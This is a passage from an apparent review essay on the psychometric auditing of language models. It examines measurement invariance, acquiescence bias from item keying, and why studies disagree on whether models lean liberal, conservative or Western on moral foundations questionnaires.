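Researchers estimate an intercept from the answers of many members of a population. A model belongs to neither A nor B, so nothing in the factor model determines which intercept to use. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the situation to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a 0 that the robot is dead. They point out that the loadings and intercepts of a test calibrated on English-speaking adults, for example, may not hold for a language model. They also raise the possibility that models have no trait corresponding to the human one, in which case even a correct intercept would be useless.

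Testing a model in each population's own language may make the comparison valid. A model learns a language from what its speakers write, so it may have learned the associations that make people in B agree more. If so, the model in the first example would score about 3.1 in A's language and 3.7 in B's, and comparing it with each population in that population's language would correctly show a gap of 0.1 both times. But if it scored 3.1 in both languages, the auditor could not tell whether the wording had no effect on the model or the model had expressed less regard for purity in B's language.

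Models' scores change with the language of the questions. *AIPsychoBench* (2025), a set of psychological tests adapted for language models, covered eight languages and 112 subcategories of traits. In 43 of the subcategories, scores in other languages differed from those in English by 5% to 20.2%. An auditor who questions a model only in English and then compares its scores with those of people who answered in Korean or Arabic has not matched the wording of the questions.

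Another approach is to treat models as a separate population and estimate their intercepts from many models' answers. Comparing them with people would first require the same factors to appear in both groups. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which three models completed a standard personality questionnaire. Their answers did not group into the five factors found in people, and the factor model's fit was far below acceptable levels even where alpha looked acceptable. This is a failure at the configural level, so there is not yet a common construct to which an intercept could apply. Three models from 2023 are a small and dated sample, but a much larger study gives further reason for doubt. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) collected 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires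 and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models in their main scores. If so many questionnaires share one dimension, a model's score on any one of them may reveal little about the trait that questionnaire was written to measure.

Auditors could also study what the scores mean by finding out what models with high purity scores do differently from models with low ones. This would be valuable, and it is close to what Welzel recommends for countries. But it would only establish what a score means among models. To place people and models on one scale, researchers would need to give both the same tasks and find that the same score goes with the same behaviour.

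### Whether the critics' exemption covers audits

Kusano and colleagues would relax the invariance requirement for comparisons between societies. An audit of a single model, however, compares one respondent's score with a group's norms and uses the result to judge that respondent, much as an employer does with an applicant's test score. The judgment can have consequences if a developer retrains the model or a customer rejects it. According to the critics' own account of its origins, invariance testing was meant for this kind of case.

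Their other arguments are also weaker for a single model. Averaging over a thousand people removes many individual quirks of interpretation. Asking one model the same question 50 times, as Abdulhai and colleagues did, reduces the effect of randomness in its output, but if the model reads an item in an unusual way, that reading will affect all 50 answers. One model's scores also cannot be correlated with outside variables, since a correlation needs many cases. The correlations found among countries cannot be used instead, because they describe how people's answers relate to their circumstances.

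Didenko and colleagues, whose benchmark uses the emancipative values index, discuss the dispute and point out that the index fails the test among people too. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands that a model meet a standard that people do not. But it doesn't support comparing the model with those people, because a problem in the human scores adds to the uncertainty about the model's scores.

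For individuals, in fact, the usual rule is too lenient. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, points out that scalar invariance answers a question that testers seldom ask. It ensures that two people with the same level of a trait have the same expected score. Someone reading test results starts from the scores and wants to know whether two people with the same score have the same expected level of the trait. Sočan shows that the best estimate, when scalar invariance holds, is

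expected level = κ(1 − ω) + ωC

Here C is the level that the score implies at face value, and κ (kappa) is the average level in the person's group. The reliability ω (omega) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the trait. The estimate lies between the person's result and the group's average, and it is closer to the average when the test is less reliable.

Suppose two people both have a face-value level of 1.0, in standard deviations of the trait, but one belongs to a group that averages 0 and the other to a group that averages 0.5. If reliability is .7 in both groups, their expected levels are 0.70 and 0.85. If it is .5 in both, they are 0.50 and 0.75, and the gap of 0.25 exceeds the 0.2 that Sočan tentatively treats as negligible. The Belgian results suggest that reliability that low is realistic for the short form of MFQ-1, although alpha and omega are not quite the same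 measure.

The problem is often small with a better test. Sočan reanalysed a 10-item resilience scale completed by Slovenians with more and less education, for whom its reliabilities were .79 and .84. The bias was noticeable only among people who scored 12 or lower out of 40. But the correction requires the average score and the reliability for each person's group, and an auditor has neither for a model. Using group A's figures would pull the model's estimated score towards A's average, creating some of the resemblance that the audit was supposed to test.

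The exemption might cover a different kind of audit, one that compares groups of models. Someone could compare the average score of fifty models made in China with that of fifty made in the United States, and check whether the scores predict how the models behave. If they did, the critics' arguments would apply about as well as they do to countries.

### Comparisons that survive

Auditors can give identical items to two versions of one model, for instance before and after further training, and compare the scores without needing invariance across populations or an intercept borrowed from people. If the intercept and loading are the same for both versions, the intercept cancels out, and the difference between the scores reflects only a change in the construct. Even if they differ, the auditor learns that the answers changed. The meaning of that change is less certain, because training can also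 make a model more inclined to agree with whatever it reads. This risk is serious, since Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, attribute most of what looks like personality in models to the instruments.

Auditors can also compare answers to single items within one language. The claim "The model rates divorce as more acceptable than most Swedes do" concerns one question, so it remains true even if views on divorce, abortion and homosexuality form no common factor. The model and the Swedes should be given the same Swedish wording and answer options. This claim covers only divorce, and a claim about permissiveness in general would again need an intercept.

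Very large gaps can also remain after allowing for different intercepts. If plausible intercepts range from 0 to 0.6, as in the first example, a model that scores 1.2 has a purity of between 0.6 and 1.2, at least 1.8 below both populations. But it is hard to decide which intercepts are plausible for a model. The small Gemma model that Andersen and Dichas tested scored 6.3 points above the Norwegian average on care, or about one point per item on a six-point answer scale. That is about twice the gap that a half-point shift in wording could produce. In the 2023 personality experiment, however, models' tendency to agree reached 1.5 points on the answer scale, which would be more than enough to produce a gap of that size.

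The contrast between Gemma's scores is better evidence. A general tendency to agree would have raised loyalty, authority and purity along with care and fairness, yet Gemma was close to the Norwegian averages on those three. Subtracting the gap on loyalty from the gap on care removes any shift that affects all items equally, but not shifts that affect only the care items, so the auditor would still want to check whether the pattern holds on differently worded questions.

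Small gaps between model and human scores are much less informative. Sühr and colleagues note that average human scores on one personality test lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a 1-to-5 scale, so a model that favours the middle of the scale will score much as humans do. They recommend tests that a claim could easily fail, such as whether models' answers have the same factor structure as humans' answers.

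### From distance to fault

Even when scores can be compared, a gap between a model's score and a population's average is a fault only if the model should have been closer to that population, and the average may not be a good target. If half of a country's people rate purity at 2 and the other half at 4, a model that scores 3 matches the average but no individual's rating. Majorities can also be wrong. If a country's public condemns homosexuality, a model whose answers are more accepting will show a gap, but many people would object more strongly to a model whose answers matched the public's.

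One possible baseline is the user's own society. The argument for it is that people should be able to get help with a family dispute or a school essay without absorbing a foreign company's morals, and that a society's members should settle its values. This baseline is also the simplest to measure against, because the auditor can use one language and one human sample, although the model's own intercept remains unknown. Its weakness is that it assumes a society has one set of values. Black and White Americans, for example, differ in how closely purity and authority are tied to conservatism, and a dissenter in a conservative country may want a model because it does not repeat their neighbours' views.

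A world average is an appealing baseline because, if one model serves people everywhere, no nation has a special claim to set its values. But the average can count each country equally or each person equally, and counting each person equally would make India and China together about a third of the total. Non-invariance also distorts this baseline the most. In the first example, the two populations' mean scores average 3.3, although views in both average 3.0. If B has nine times as many people as A, counting each person equally raises the average score to 3.54, and a model with exactly the views of both populations could appear to undervalue purity by about half a point.

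Others want a model to have no political lean at all. Abdulhai and colleagues come close to this in their ethics statement. Their worry about political bias is especially relevant to a system with many millions of users, since even a slight influence on each could add up. Measurement is also somewhat less of an obstacle here, at least in Sweden, where the items worked in much the same way from the far left to the far right. But it is hard to define what having no lean would mean. The midpoint of the answer scale doesn't work, because a middling rating for purity is itself a moral position, one that a devout believer and a committed libertarian might both reject. The midpoint between a country's left and right is easier to defend, but it differs between countries and changes from one election to the next.

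Someone who wants a neutral model may care less about the model's own position than about whether it treats people on each side alike, for example by helping equally well with essays for and against abortion. An auditor can check this by comparing the essays, without a moral score for the model or an average for any population.

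## What models answer when given moral questionnaires

Researchers who score models' own answers have reached different conclusions about the models' politics. Those who tested early language models mostly found that the answers resembled those of conservatives. Most of those who tested chatbots in 2024 and 2025 report a liberal lean, although one team found no consistent direction. The models changed over these years, but researchers also changed the questions, prompts and comparison groups.

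### Older models that resembled conservatives

Abdulhai and colleagues tested DaVinci2, DaVinci3, PaLM and two smaller versions of GPT-3, Curie and Babbage. Curie was closest to the Korean conservatives, at a distance of 3.50, and Babbage was closest to the conservative American students, at 2.60. In all, four of the five models were closest to a conservative group. The exception, DaVinci3, was closest to the Korean moderates, but the Korean liberals were only 0.02 further away.

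DaVinci2 resembled conservatives because its five scores were fairly close together, but a respondent who ignores the questions also produces similar scores across the board. To see whether the scores depended on context, the researchers put 50 random passages of dialogue from books before the questionnaire. DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores hardly changed, its care and authority scores varied more, and PaLM's scores were steadier overall. These results rule out pure noise but not a habit of choosing certain numbers, which would also persist when the passage changed.

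Abdulhai and colleagues considered whether GPT-3's training data contained completed questionnaires, most of them from conservatives. That seems unlikely, since liberals far outnumbered conservatives in the best-known American samples. They also suggested that later training had partly corrected a conservative bias in DaVinci3. They believed OpenAI had trained this version with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide further training.

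Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, studied an older type of model, related to Google's BERT, that classifies text instead of writing it. Such a model cannot give a rating, so they had it estimate how likely each answer option was to follow from the wording of an item. They turned these probabilities into scores and compared them with the averages of politically moderate Americans. The models usually scored higher than the Americans on loyalty, authority and purity, which Pellert and colleagues associate with conservative views.

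A model can get a high score by this method just because an item's wording goes well with a phrase like "strongly agree". Results from another questionnaire, Schwartz's PVQ-RR, add to the doubt. Most of the models scored low on most values, and one, DistilRoBERTa, scored low on everything except pleasure, excitement and, to some extent, helping others. A conservative person would be expected to score high on tradition and conformity. Pellert and colleagues describe the models' traits as metaphorical and call for more work on whether the scores are valid.

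### Chatbots compared with American liberals and conservatives

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and a version of the open model Vicuna with few safety restrictions. They gave the models the agree-or-disagree statements from the second of Graham and colleagues' 2009 studies, and compared the answers with those of that study's 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives. The table shows how far the four models' pooled default answers were above each group's average on a six-point scale.

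| Foundation | Above liberals by | Above conservatives by |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 |
| Purity | 1.70 | 0.65 |

The models were closer to liberals on care and fairness and closer to conservatives on the other three moral foundations, so Smith-Vaniz and colleagues concluded that the models had no consistent political lean. The distance measure that Abdulhai and colleagues used would instead classify the models as somewhat conservative, because the gaps between the models and liberals add up to 4.41, compared with 3.49 for conservatives.

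A third conclusion is possible if the models simply tend to agree with statements. Their gaps from conservatives are all fairly similar and average 0.70. Subtracting that average from each gap leaves differences whose absolute values add up to only 0.60. The same calculation for liberals, where the average gap is 0.88, gives 2.59. After this correction for a general tendency to agree, the models look very much like conservatives. But this may again be the effect of a flat profile, so the answers support three different conclusions, none of them securely.

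The researchers also asked the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative would. The liberal prompt worked well, producing scores that differed from those of real liberals by a total of 0.82. Under the conservative prompt, the total difference from real conservatives was 3.15, and only the fairness score changed significantly from its default. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' basic outlook resembles their representation of conservatism. The models may also have already agreed with most statements, which would leave little for a conservative prompt to change. The liberal prompt, by contrast, lowered purity and authority by about 1.6 points each.

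Two details of the design make the numbers less certain. The significance tests treat repeated answers from four models as if they came from many separate respondents. The paper also scores answers from 1 to 6, but the example in its published prompt uses a scale from 0 to 5. If a model used the example's scale instead, its answers would be off by a full point, which is larger than eight of the ten gaps in the table.

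Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, gave the questionnaire to 12 open models, either with no political prompt or with instructions to answer as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative. Each model answered 50 times under each condition. The human comparison groups were the same internet volunteers, American students and South Korean students that Abdulhai and colleagues had used. Münker reports that the models lean left, since their answers in the liberal role were closer to those of real liberals (an average gap of 0.67 per foundation, on a scale from 0 to 5) than their answers in the conservative role were to those of real conservatives (0.97). Münker also reports a Western bias, based on an average gap of 0.86 for Koreans and 0.81 for Americans.

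The first comparison measures how well models imitate each side, and a model with no lean of its own could still be bad at imitating conservatives. The moderate role is a better guide to where a model ends up without a push to either side, and its results suggest the opposite lean. Averaged over the 12 models in Münker's published distances, the moderate role was closer to conservatives than to liberals in all three samples: 0.54 from conservatives against 0.63 from liberals among the internet volunteers, 0.73 against 1.03 among the Americans, and 0.65 against 0.80 among the Koreans.

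The same distances do not support a general Western bias either. Models in the liberal role were slightly closer to Korean liberals (0.76) than to American ones (0.78), and models in the moderate role were equally close to both countries' moderates (0.70). Only models in the conservative role were further from Korean conservatives (1.12) than from American ones (0.95). The prompt may also be faulty, because the published example lists six answers, from 0 to 5, but allows only replies from 1 to 5, which leaves out the strongest disagreement.

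### Rankings, political scales and ratings of wrongdoing

In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) tested seven commercial systems: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4, DeepSeek R1, Perplexity and Mistral's Le Chat. The models read a short description of each of the five moral foundations, ranked the foundations by importance in their own ethical reasoning, and estimated how a typical person would weigh them. They did not answer MFQ-1.

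All seven models ranked care first and fairness second. This is also the usual human pattern, though Neuman and colleagues treat it as a liberal one. Norwegians and politically moderate Americans both score higher on care and fairness than on the other three foundations. Four of the models ranked purity third, above loyalty and authority, whereas moderate Americans score lowest on purity. The description of purity may explain this, because it mentioned self-discipline and self-improvement, and GPT-4o's justification of the ranking included self-regulation.

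The stronger evidence in the paper comes from a dozen established measures of political ideology. ChatGPT and Perplexity leaned furthest left, Claude and DeepSeek leaned moderately left, and Mistral and Meta's model leaned modestly left, while Gemini had no measurable lean. The researchers compared each model's answers with its own estimate of how a typical politically active American would answer. A model that greatly overestimated how conservative Americans are would therefore look more liberal than it is. The researchers found no sign of this, since ChatGPT and Perplexity gave more liberal estimates than the other models did. They add that using the midpoints of the scales as the reference would give nearly the same results.

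One of these measures, the Pew Ideology Index, also allows a comparison with real people. It offers a choice between a liberal and a conservative answer on ten issues, such as immigration and government regulation, and scores run from −10 (liberal) to +10 (conservative). Americans have consistently averaged around zero, and all seven models estimated the average at between 0 and 1. ChatGPT chose the liberal answer on all ten issues and Perplexity on nine, while Meta's model scored zero. This is good evidence that ChatGPT answers to the left of the American public on this index, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about moral foundations.

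*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* has the best human comparison of the American audits. It covers 21 models from six companies and uses 116 vignettes, each describing an act that violates one foundation or, in some cases, only a social convention. In one, a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders. The models rated how wrong each act was, from 0 to 4, and the study compared their ratings with those a nationally representative sample of Americans gave the same vignettes in a 2015 paper.

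The study reports that the models had a liberal slant. They rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, but were more lenient on the binding foundations, so a general tendency to give high ratings cannot explain the slant. The largest gap was on loyalty. The study suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to value, so this gap may have little to do with politics.

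The study also found that models that rated loyalty violations harshly tended to rate authority and purity violations harshly too, as people do. But unlike in people, care and fairness ratings were not strongly related, and care ratings went with authority and purity ratings instead. Care and fairness scores therefore may not reflect one shared "individualizing" outlook in models, and calling that outlook liberal requires a further assumption. The human ratings also come from one American sample, and some acts, such as breaking a curfew, may seem more or less serious elsewhere.

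*Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, a 2026 conference paper by Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, used 90 of these vignettes to compare six models from the United States, France and China. On average, the models rated unfair acts as the most wrong (2.86 out of 4) and disloyal acts as the least wrong (1.50). Without human ratings of the same acts, this is not evidence that the models weigh fairness more heavily than loyalty, because the disloyal acts may be milder. In one, an employee jokes with competitors about the company's bad year. The Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, gave the harshest ratings overall, averaging 2.69, compared with 2.10 to 2.29 for the other five.

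*PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-play test, also suggests that models lean left. The eight models tested averaged 16.4 out of 20 on liberal traits and 9.34 on conservative ones, and scored lowest on deference to authority (6.14) and attachment to tradition (7.12). They differed little from one another on most traits. The scores are on the benchmark's own scale, so they show which traits the models expressed more strongly, but not how far the models are from any country's public.

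### A comparison with Norwegians

The audit by Andersen and Dichas is unusual because its human sample is neither American nor made up of students. They tested six small models. Three failed the attention check, including two specialised in Norwegian. A model that is fluent in a questionnaire's language evidently does not always respond to the content of the questions.

Two models passed the check with the answer scale in either order, low to high or high to low, and each differed from Norwegians in its own way. Gemma 4 stood out for scoring higher than Norwegians on care and fairness. Qwen3-14B exceeded them by less on those two but scored much higher on purity, at 26.7 against the Norwegian average of 20.0. An auditor using American political labels might call Gemma 4 liberal but would struggle to label Qwen3-14B.

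Neither profile would be strange in a Norwegian, judging by the measure of distance that Andersen and Dichas used, the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the model's five scores, μ (mu) is the five Norwegian averages, and Σ (sigma) is the table of variances and covariances among Norwegians. Among Norwegians, d² averages about 5, the number of foundations. Gemma 4 has a d² of 3.65, so it is closer to the national average than a typical Norwegian is. If people's scores are roughly normally distributed, about 60% of Norwegians are further from the average than Gemma 4, and about 28% are further from it than Qwen3-14B, which has a d² of 6.26.

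The difference an audit finds between a model and a group's average can be statistically significant and still be smaller than the ordinary differences between members of the group. Such a difference may have a larger social effect in a model than in one person, though, because a single model answers millions of people.

### Models on the World Values Survey map

The claim that models are Western often comes from the Inglehart–Welzel map. In the best-known audit using the map, published in 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) repeats the procedure with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varies the instructions given to them.

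Both audits use ten survey questions. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the topics: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities, and the qualities that children should learn. Principal component analysis reduces the answers to two weighted sums, PC1 and PC2, chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation between people. The auditor then rescales these to match the published map:

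x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A higher x means more self-expression, and a higher y means more secular-rational values. The auditor applies the same weights to a model's ten answers and looks for the countries closest to the resulting point. The nearest matches also depend on which countries are included. The 2026 audit kept only the 88 with complete data, compared with 107 in the original. Several of the missing countries are in Europe, where Tao and colleagues had found some of the closest matches.

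Several of the questions ask about the respondent's own life, which a model does not have. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), which turns the same ten topics into scenarios, lists being unhappy, distrusting people and refusing to sign petitions as answers that count towards survival values, and saying that God is very important in one's life as one that counts towards traditional values. A chatbot that developers have trained to sound cheerful and trusting, and that says God plays no part in its life because it is a computer program, will therefore move towards self-expression and secular values. Protestant Europe lies in that corner of the map, and the model could end up there without holding a Western view on any moral question.

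The human side of the comparison is also weak, given Alemán and Woods's doubts about both axes. Only two of the ten topics, homosexuality and abortion, are among the choice items, which compare best across countries.

Researchers must also decide which countries count as Western. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) follows the political scientist Samuel Huntington in classing Turkey, Japan, South Korea, Chile and Argentina as non-Western, although it says the last four meet the other WEIRD criteria. A model whose answers resemble those of rich, educated societies could therefore be called Western or non-Western, depending on which of those societies' answers happen to be closest to its own.

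### Why the verdicts conflict

The table lists the audits' main conclusions about models' moral foundations and political lean. None of them tested measurement invariance between the models and the people they were compared with.

| Audit | What the models did | Reference population | Verdict | Checks on comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Rated MFQ-1 items | Internet volunteers; American and Korean students | Mostly conservative | None |
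| Pellert and colleagues | Matched answers to MFQ-1 items | Politically moderate Americans | More weight on conservative foundations | None |
| Smith-Vaniz and colleagues | Rated agreement with statements | American volunteers of 2009 | No consistent direction | None |
| Münker | Rated MFQ-1 items in political roles | Same three samples as Abdulhai and colleagues | Left-leaning and Western | None |
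| Neuman and colleagues | Ranked foundations; answered political scales | Models' own estimates of Americans | Nearly all lean left | Estimates compared with known Pew averages |
| *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* | Rated how wrong acts are | Representative American sample | Liberal slant that grows with capability | Correlations between foundations, only partly as in people |
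| Andersen and Dichas | Rated MFQ-1 items in Norwegian | 1,282 Norwegians | Differs by model | Attention check |

The form of the question explains much of the conflict. When models rate their agreement with statements, a tendency to agree raises all five scores, and the resulting profile looks conservative or matches nobody. Ranking the foundations prevents this, because a model cannot put all five first, but the order it produces is one that most people share. Oliver and colleagues cite work in which models' scores on MFQ-1 did not correlate with their scores on the vignettes. If so, an auditor using MFQ-1 and another using the vignettes could reach different conclusions about the same model's morals.

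Prompts affect the scores nearly as much. When Andersen and Dichas told Gemma 4 to answer as an ordinary Norwegian, without mentioning any moral values, its d² fell from 3.65 to 2.05. Other experiments show that such scores can change easily when questions are reworded or reordered.

Auditors mostly gave older and newer models different tests, so it is harder to tell how much of the conflict comes from changes in the models themselves. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* avoids this problem by giving all 21 models the same vignettes. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average, and their answers gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. Neuman and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and found that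 it generally increased the liberal lean. So chatbots probably moved to the left of the early models, at least by American standards.

The literature can also look more unanimous than it is. Neuman and colleagues found a dozen papers from 2022 to 2025 reporting that models lean left and none reporting otherwise, but Abdulhai and colleagues and Pellert and colleagues both published contrary results in those years. The models they tested are now obsolete, though none of the audits described here covers the most capable models of late 2026 either.

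### The defence that the questionnaires are valid across societies

Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025), in *The Ethics Engine*, present software that lets researchers with little programming experience give psychological questionnaires to models. They also defend the practice against the charge of Western bias, arguing that moral foundations theory has held up in diverse cultures, even though cultures weigh the foundations differently. On their account, an auditor who gives MFQ-1 to a model is using a tool that works across human societies, whatever its limitations.

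The studies they cite for this do not support it well. The 2011 validation by Graham and colleagues had few participants from outside the West, and Doğruyol and colleagues found that factor loadings differed between WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies. A third study, from 2014, tested the questionnaire in New Zealand, where the five-factor model also fitted poorly. A fourth, from 2012, is about libertarians and used data from visitors to YourMorals.org. The last was published in 1993, 12 years before Haidt, Graham and Nosek began work on the questionnaire.

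Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos also cite Atari and colleagues' paper as a comprehensive review of the evidence, although Atari and colleagues concede that MFQ-1 failed across 27 countries. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos mistakenly treat support for the theory as support for the questionnaire. Oliver and colleagues similarly claim that the theory's structure generalises well across cultures, but they also cite Iurino and Saucier's doubts about the questionnaire and treat their own results as practical profiles, not as evidence of fixed inner traits.

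In the second part of the defence, Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos argue that the averages, variation and correlations in models' answers are close enough to those in people's answers for human questionnaires to work on both. Their own demonstration suggests otherwise. They and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh gave GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers attitudes such as submission to established authorities. With neutral prompts, the models scored about half as high as typical people, and their answers varied far less than people's do. The paper leaves to future research whether the correlations found in people's answers also hold in models.

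The software's most promising use does not depend on this defence. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos are less interested in a model's score than in how much it changes with the prompt, and how this differs between models. If one model's authoritarianism score rises sharply when it is told to answer as a conservative and another's does not change, researchers learn something about how the two models respond to political cues without having to compare either with a human population.

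## Experiments on whether the questionnaires measure anything stable in models

A model can give the same answers to a questionnaire every time without having an attitude behind them. If it tends to pick high numbers, its scores will be high and repeatable whatever the items say. In June 2026, Meyer and colleagues reported a test that distinguishes this habit from an attitude. They applied it to 56 models, 46 of them free to download and 10 commercial, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. They tested personality and willingness to take risks rather than morality, but the problem they found comes from how items are keyed, which can affect a questionnaire on any subject.

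### Separating a trait from a response bias

The test needs both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for the same trait. For neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious person agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second, whereas a respondent with a response bias towards high numbers gives both a high rating.

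Let m be the midpoint of the answer scale, θ (theta) a respondent's level on the trait and b the respondent's bias. Apart from random error, the average answers to the forward-keyed items (F) and the reverse-keyed items (R) are

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them together. Adding the equations gives F + R = 2m + 2b, and subtracting the second from the first gives F − R = 2θ − 2m. Rearranged, these become

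θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model answers an anxiety questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5 and averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its anxiety level is 3.2, barely above the midpoint of 3, and its bias is 1.0, meaning that it rates every item a full point too high. An auditor who used only the forward-keyed items would report 4.2, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would flip the 3.8 around the midpoint and report 2.2. The same model could therefore look either very anxious or rather calm.

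The correlation between F and R across many respondents shows whether the respondents differ more in the trait or in bias. The covariance of F and R equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so the correlation is negative when the trait varies more and positive when bias does. If random error is small, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents, where ρ (rho) is the correlation.

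Meyer and colleagues gave the models a 300-item inventory of five personality traits, with roughly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Answers to the two kinds of item correlated at between −.69 and −.82 among people, depending on the trait, and at between +.61 and +.81 among models. Response bias, the tendency to answer high or low whatever the item says, therefore explains 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% of the variation between models. Five models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations among the remaining models were still between +.55 and +.74. Difficulty with negation doesn't explain the result either, since leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation made almost no difference.

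The models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, as they would if the content of the items had little effect on the answers. This counts against another explanation for the percentages, which describe differences between models. If developers had trained every model to be equally calm and agreeable, the models would hardly differ in those traits, and bias would explain most of the remaining variation even if each model had a firm personality. But their trait estimates should then be well above or below the midpoint.

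Some models favoured high numbers and others low ones, so auditors cannot correct for the bias by subtracting the same amount from every model's scores. The bias is smaller in more capable models, but it does not disappear. Among the downloadable models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the link between size and bias was not statistically significant for any trait. The commercial models were less biased than the downloadable ones, with a bias about as large as a typical person's on two of the five traits and about twice as large on two others.

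Newer models may not be better respondents. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 47 text-generating models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, answer a workplace survey as 100 real Lithuanian employees would. In five of ten product lines, the newest release matched the human data less well than an earlier release did, and it was not clearly better in any of the ten. This evidence is indirect, because imitating employees is a different task from answering for oneself.

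Response bias also makes a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks, adding 24 measures of risk-taking to the five personality traits. In models, the larger a scale's share of reverse-keyed items, the less consistent the answers were across its items (a correlation of −.95, against −.41 in people). On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, models' answers had an alpha of .85 to .96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced scales, the average correlation between items was close to zero. The pattern held for all ten ways they presented the questions.

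### Keying in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Neither MFQ-1 nor the 36-statement MFQ-2 has reverse-keyed items, so an auditor can't use scores from either one alone to separate a model's trait level from its response bias. A score of 4.2 could come from a trait level of 4.2 with no bias, a level of 3.2 with a bias of 1.0, or any other pair that adds up to 4.2.

A claim such as "this model values purity more than Norwegians do" is therefore unsafe when it rests on the purity score alone. Comparisons between foundations are safer, because subtracting one score from another removes any bias they share. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was most consistent within a single questionnaire, as this subtraction requires. MFQ-1 has three relevance items and three agreement items for every foundation, so a bias that affects only one format should also cancel out.

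The subtraction fails when answers are close to the top of the scale. If a model would rate the care items 4.8 out of 5 without any bias, a bias of 1.0 can raise that rating by only 0.2, but it raises a purity score of 2.5 to 3.5. The gap between the two foundations shrinks from 2.3 to 1.5, and the flatter profile can again look conservative.

MFQ-2 offers a rough check, which MFQ-1 does not, for whether a model tends to agree with items regardless of their content. Its equality and proportionality items are in tension, so an auditor should suspect this tendency if a model strongly agrees with both, although a person can sincerely see merit in each.

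The better remedy is to write reverse-keyed items, such as a statement that children have no need to learn respect for authority. Auditors would have to give the new items to people too, since existing human averages come from the old ones. Meyer and colleagues suggest keeping the wording and reversing the answer scale for half of the items, which would be easier but has not yet been tested.

### Rewording, answer order and repetition

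Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested MFQ-1 itself in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They gave it to 17 models, from a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and counted how many answers stayed exactly the same after each of three changes.

| Change | Average share of answers unchanged | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the items | 63% | 41% (Gemma 3 12B) | 85% (Centaur) |
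| Listing the answer options in reverse order | 58% | 40% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 72% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Ending the prompt with "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:" | 88% | 61% (Gemma 3 1B) | 97% (three models) |

Models are about as consistent as people when items are reworded, although their figures look poor. Jung and colleagues gave the original and reworded items to 144 Americans, and on MFQ-1 the models' consistency was within the normal human range. Rewording can slightly change what a sentence means, and people's answers change too. This result also counts against the idea that models merely recite memorised answers, because the reworded items were new.

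Reversing the order of the answer options changed 42% of answers on average, even though the meaning stayed the same. Part of this is ordinary randomness, since even swapping a colon for a question mark changed about a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. The 42% also counts a move from 4 to 5 the same as one from 0 to 5. But across the 17 models, reversing the options changed more than three times as many answers as the punctuation swap did, so answer order has an effect of its own.

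Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, found the same weakness when models choose between two options. They gave 35 model configurations each pair of options in both orders. All 18 configurations with enough usable answers showed a significant preference for one position, ten for the first and eight for the second. Most of the preferences were small, but the most affected model picked the first option about 66% of the time. In an experiment by Brucks and Toubia, which Didenko and colleagues describe, GPT-4 chose the same position up to 92% of the time.

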